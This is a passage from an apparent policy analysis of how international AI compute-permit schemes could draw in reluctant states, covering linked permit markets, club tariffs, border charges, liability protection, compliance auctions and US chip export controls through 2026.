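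To see why, suppose two countries would each use 100 units of compute without a limit. The first government thinks every unit used anywhere in the world does its country harm worth 30, and the second puts the harm at 10. Without a link, each government tightens its cap until the last cut costs as much as the harm it prevents at home. With a link, it also considers what its developers earn or pay in the permit market. If cutting is twice as expensive in one country as in the other, the governments issue these numbers of permits:

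| Where cutting is cheaper | Worried country | Less worried country | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worried country, no link | 70 | 95 | 165 |
| Worried country, linked | 65 | 105 | 170 |
| Less worried country, no link | 85 | 90 | 175 |
| Less worried country, linked | 75 | 95 | 170 |

In the second row, the less worried government issues 105 permits, more than its developers would use with no limit, because they can sell spare permits abroad for 20 each. The worried government issues fewer than before, since its developers can buy permits for 20 instead of making cuts that cost up to 30. Total use rises by 5, but it falls by 5 if cutting is cheaper in the less worried country.

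In both cases, the worried country is worse off with the link than without it, because it pays for permits its partner created for sale. It would gain if both governments first fixed their caps at the old levels. A treaty that linked compute markets should therefore set the caps for several years in advance. The treaty would also have to harmonise price ceilings. If one authority sold unlimited permits at 30, developers in the other country could buy them too, and neither cap would limit compute use once permits reached that price.

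Linking two permit markets improves liquidity but does not extend coverage if both already have caps. It extends coverage only when the prospect of a link persuades a state to set up a scheme. This may be the easiest way to bring in a state that would never submit to a foreign regulator, but it makes each state's cap depend on the other's honesty.

### Tariffs and trade bans

A state that would benefit from a global limit may still prefer to let other states comply while it does not. To discourage this, William Nordhaus's 2015 article *Climate Clubs* proposes that a club of states agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how polluting the goods were to produce.

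Nordhaus modelled 15 regions, with carbon prices of $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, no stable coalition cut emissions much more than its members would have separately. Even a small tariff could sustain a large club, although higher carbon prices required higher tariffs. He wanted governments to amend trade law so that outsiders could not lawfully retaliate. If they did retaliate, maintaining the club would cost members more than it does in his model.

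Outsiders have more reason to join a club of this kind as it grows. Suppose joining a compute scheme would cost a country $6 billion a year and the tariff is 2%. If the country exports $200 billion of goods to the members, the duties are about $4 billion and it stays out. If more of its customers join and those exports reach $500 billion, the duties rise to $10 billion and joining costs less than staying out. But a government that expected AI leadership to decide its place in the world would probably not give up that leadership to avoid a 2% tariff.

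The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the usual example of successful trade penalties. Members banned trade in these chemicals with non-members, and later also in certain products containing them, such as refrigerators. By 2009, every state in the United Nations had ratified the treaty. The bans were only part of the reason. Chemical companies had also found substitutes, and developing countries had extra time to comply and a fund that paid for much of the change.

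The treaty's members also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a banned solvent. They decided this was not feasible because customs officers could not tell such goods from others. AI models present the same difficulty, because a model's weights do not show whether its developer held permits. A ban on trade in chips would be easier to enforce.

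### Border charges and shared routes

The EU's border charge applies to individual goods rather than whole countries. Importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity owe a charge for the emissions from making them, based on the price of EU allowances. They can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad. A foreign government therefore has a reason to price carbon itself and keep the revenue, even if it never joins the EU's market.

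An AI authority could charge foreign developers for the compute they use to answer customers' queries. At $1 million for a permit of 10^25 FLOP, a million queries of the size Bornstein and Bedi assume would cost a developer about $80. At that price, the charge would give outsiders little reason to join, although it would remove the cost advantage of staying out. At $14 million a permit, the charge would be about $1,120.

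The design of the charge also affects the cap. The EU sells importers an unlimited number of separate certificates, so imports do not use up allowances. If foreign developers instead had to buy ordinary compute permits for their sales, the cap would cover those sales and the market would gain buyers, but the permit price would rise for everyone.

CORSIA, the United Nations scheme for international aviation, makes airlines buy offsets when emissions rise above a baseline. It covers a route only if the states at both ends take part, but it then applies to every airline that flies the route, so an airline cannot gain an advantage by registering in a state that does not take part. Participation is voluntary until the end of 2026, and China and India have stayed out of this phase.

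Because an air route is covered only when the states at both ends take part, coverage falls quickly when states are missing. If states with 60% of the world's air traffic took part and flights were spread evenly, only 36% of traffic would be on covered routes. A compute scheme would have the same weakness if it covered a service only when both the developer's state and the customer's state took part. It could instead cover every developer that served customers in member states, wherever that developer was based.

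A developer that publishes its weights free of charge could ignore most of these penalties:

| Penalty | What it applies to | Effect on a developer of free open weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Club tariff | All exports from its country | None directly, though other exporters may press the government to join |
| Ban on AI services | Services sold to member states | None on downloads |
| Border charge | Compute behind each sale | None, unless hosts of the model must pay |
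| CORSIA-style rule | Services between participating states | None |
| Ban on chips | Hardware bought from member states | Makes training harder, unless it has another supplier |

A charge based on a model's price would collect nothing if the model is given away. A charge based on compute could apply to data-centre operators in member states, but not to people who run the model on their own machines. The chip ban applies earlier, because a developer needs hardware to build the model in the first place.

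Penalties can increase coverage a good deal, but they help liquidity only if the new members trade. A state that joins reluctantly to avoid a tariff may weaken the cap by demanding extra permits, as Russia demanded forest credits under Kyoto, or by selling permits and failing to punish its own developers for using too much compute.

### Money, recognition and legal protection

Christoph suggests two rewards to help include countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America that depend on others for chips and cloud services. Members of a permit scheme could recognise one another's audits, so that a developer would not need to satisfy a separate auditor in every country, and permit auctions could fund audit capacity. An auction of 1,000 permits at $1 million each would raise $1 billion to share.

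These countries train few of the most advanced models, so their membership would add little to coverage at first. But it would remove places where developers could move their computing. One danger of mutual recognition is that developers would look for the most lenient auditor. In the earlier example of Christoph's multiplier, a careless developer needs 160 permits for a large run and a careful one needs 80. A single auditor who mistook the careless developer for a careful one would halve that developer's obligation in every member state.

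Legal protection would appeal to developers rather than states. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify AI developers that volunteer. A certified developer would have to meet a heightened standard of care, and in return people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not sue it for damages. Several bodies would compete, and Ball includes safeguards to stop them from doing so by being lenient.

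Ball's plan includes no permits, but an authority could offer the same protection to developers that join a permit scheme. If a developer faced a 1% chance each year of a $5 billion judgment, the protection would be worth about $50 million a year to it, as much as 50 permits at $1 million each. Developers that expected the most lawsuits would gain the most from joining, so adverse selection would return in a new form. Protected developers would also lose one of their reasons to prevent misuse, and the certifier's standard would have to replace that incentive.

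The offer would do less to attract open-weight developers abroad, because a company with no property in a country has little to fear from that country's courts. Even if these developers wanted the protection, they might not meet the standard, since, as Ball notes, they often cannot monitor how people use their models.

### Paying for better compliance

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewarding developers that exceed a safety standard. The regulator first sets a minimum and bars any model that falls short. It then pairs the remaining models at random and gives a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval, to the developer of the more compliant model in each pair. The paper calls this an all-pay auction because developers spend money on compliance whether or not they win.

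The premium can draw in developers that would otherwise stay out. Suppose meeting the minimum costs $60 million and releasing the model is worth $50 million. A developer would stay out without the premium, but a 50% chance of a $40 million premium would raise the expected value of taking part to $70 million. The premium also gives developers that already meet the minimum a reason to exceed it. Bornstein and colleagues report 15% more participation and 20% more compliance than with a minimum alone.

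Those gains depend on assumptions that suit a domestic regulator better than an international one. A single score has to measure compliance, and each extra point has to cost more. More importantly, the regulator must be able to keep a failing model off the market. A non-signatory can skip the auction and publish its model's weights anyway. The auction would therefore work better for reluctant developers within a regulator's reach than for outsiders beyond it.

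Paying premiums in permits would make the permit market more active, but issuing new permits would raise total compute use. The authority could avoid this by setting aside permits from the existing cap. Cash and legal protection leave the number of permits unchanged.

### Access to chips

Access to chips is the strongest reward available, because outsiders need them for the activity the scheme is trying to limit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. An international agency would check whether each state regulated its leading AI developers properly, and members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that passed. A state that failed could regain access by complying. Belfield models this on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states without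 international safeguards.

Belfield's plan contains no tradable permits, though holding enough of them could be one of the conditions. Only a few countries would have to agree at first, because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain. He also argues that stockpiling chips before leaving would not help states for long, because newer generations soon make old ones uncompetitive.

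Suppose C has 40 units of compute, loses 10 of them each year as chips wear out, and no member will sell it more. After two years it has 20 units, the amount it would use inside the scheme with trade. After three years it has 10. If C had joined, it could have replaced its chips and bought permits to use more than 20 units when it needed them. A chip ban also prevents leakage through cheaper chips.

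All this fails if C can smuggle chips or buy them from a domestic manufacturer. Belfield accepts that restrictions encourage both, and that they push developers towards methods that need less compute. In September 2024, he judged smuggling relatively minor and self-sufficiency years if not decades away. He also expects the rules to cause resentment by dividing states into haves and have-nots. A permanent ban would give a state such as China a strong reason to build its own supply, after which the offer of foreign chips would no longer be much of an incentive.

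Offering outsiders access to chips if they join could greatly increase the agreement's coverage, and it would make the permit market more liquid if new members could trade freely. It would not have to loosen the cap, as long as the authority did not also give new members extra permits. However, if the agreement broke down, more chips would be freed from its limits.

### American conditions on chip exports

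The United States has repeatedly considered making access to chips conditional. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to Belfield's idea. According to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, the rule offered large clusters of chips and the most advanced American models to foreign organisations that accepted certain safety and security measures. It also controlled exports of some closed model weights, but the government never enforced it.

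The Trump administration drafted a different bargain in early 2026. *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report in the Indian Express, describes conditions that became stricter as the number of chips increased. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their government, and installations of up to 200,000 could require visits from American officials. For larger orders, officials were considering whether to require investment in American data centres or security guarantees. Even an installation of under 1,000 chips could need a licence, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that prevented them from being clustered.

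The Commerce Department withdrew its draft rule on global AI chip permits on 13 March 2026. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that the department gave no reason. *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that an official told Bloomberg Government the discussions had been preliminary.

A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the new rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

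That many chips could perform a little under 10^25 operations in a year, or about one permit's worth. In less than six months, they could do as much computing as Epoch AI estimates went into DeepSeek-V3.2, so the limit still allows a Chinese developer to train a model with that much computing abroad. The developer could not easily combine several data centres for a much larger run, because centres that share work count as one.

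The rule includes some of the mechanisms a permit scheme would need. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that it can apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, and that exporters are expected to keep records of data centres' checks on their customers. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that recipients with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries but must report monthly. The government says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, a measure that resembles Nordhaus's tariff.

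The rule may still change, since the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. The department also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority.

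Even if the rule survives, it does not offer outsiders the kind of bargain Belfield describes. The licence requirement depends on where a customer or its parent company is headquartered, so a Chinese developer could not escape it by accepting audits, buying permits or keeping its weights closed.
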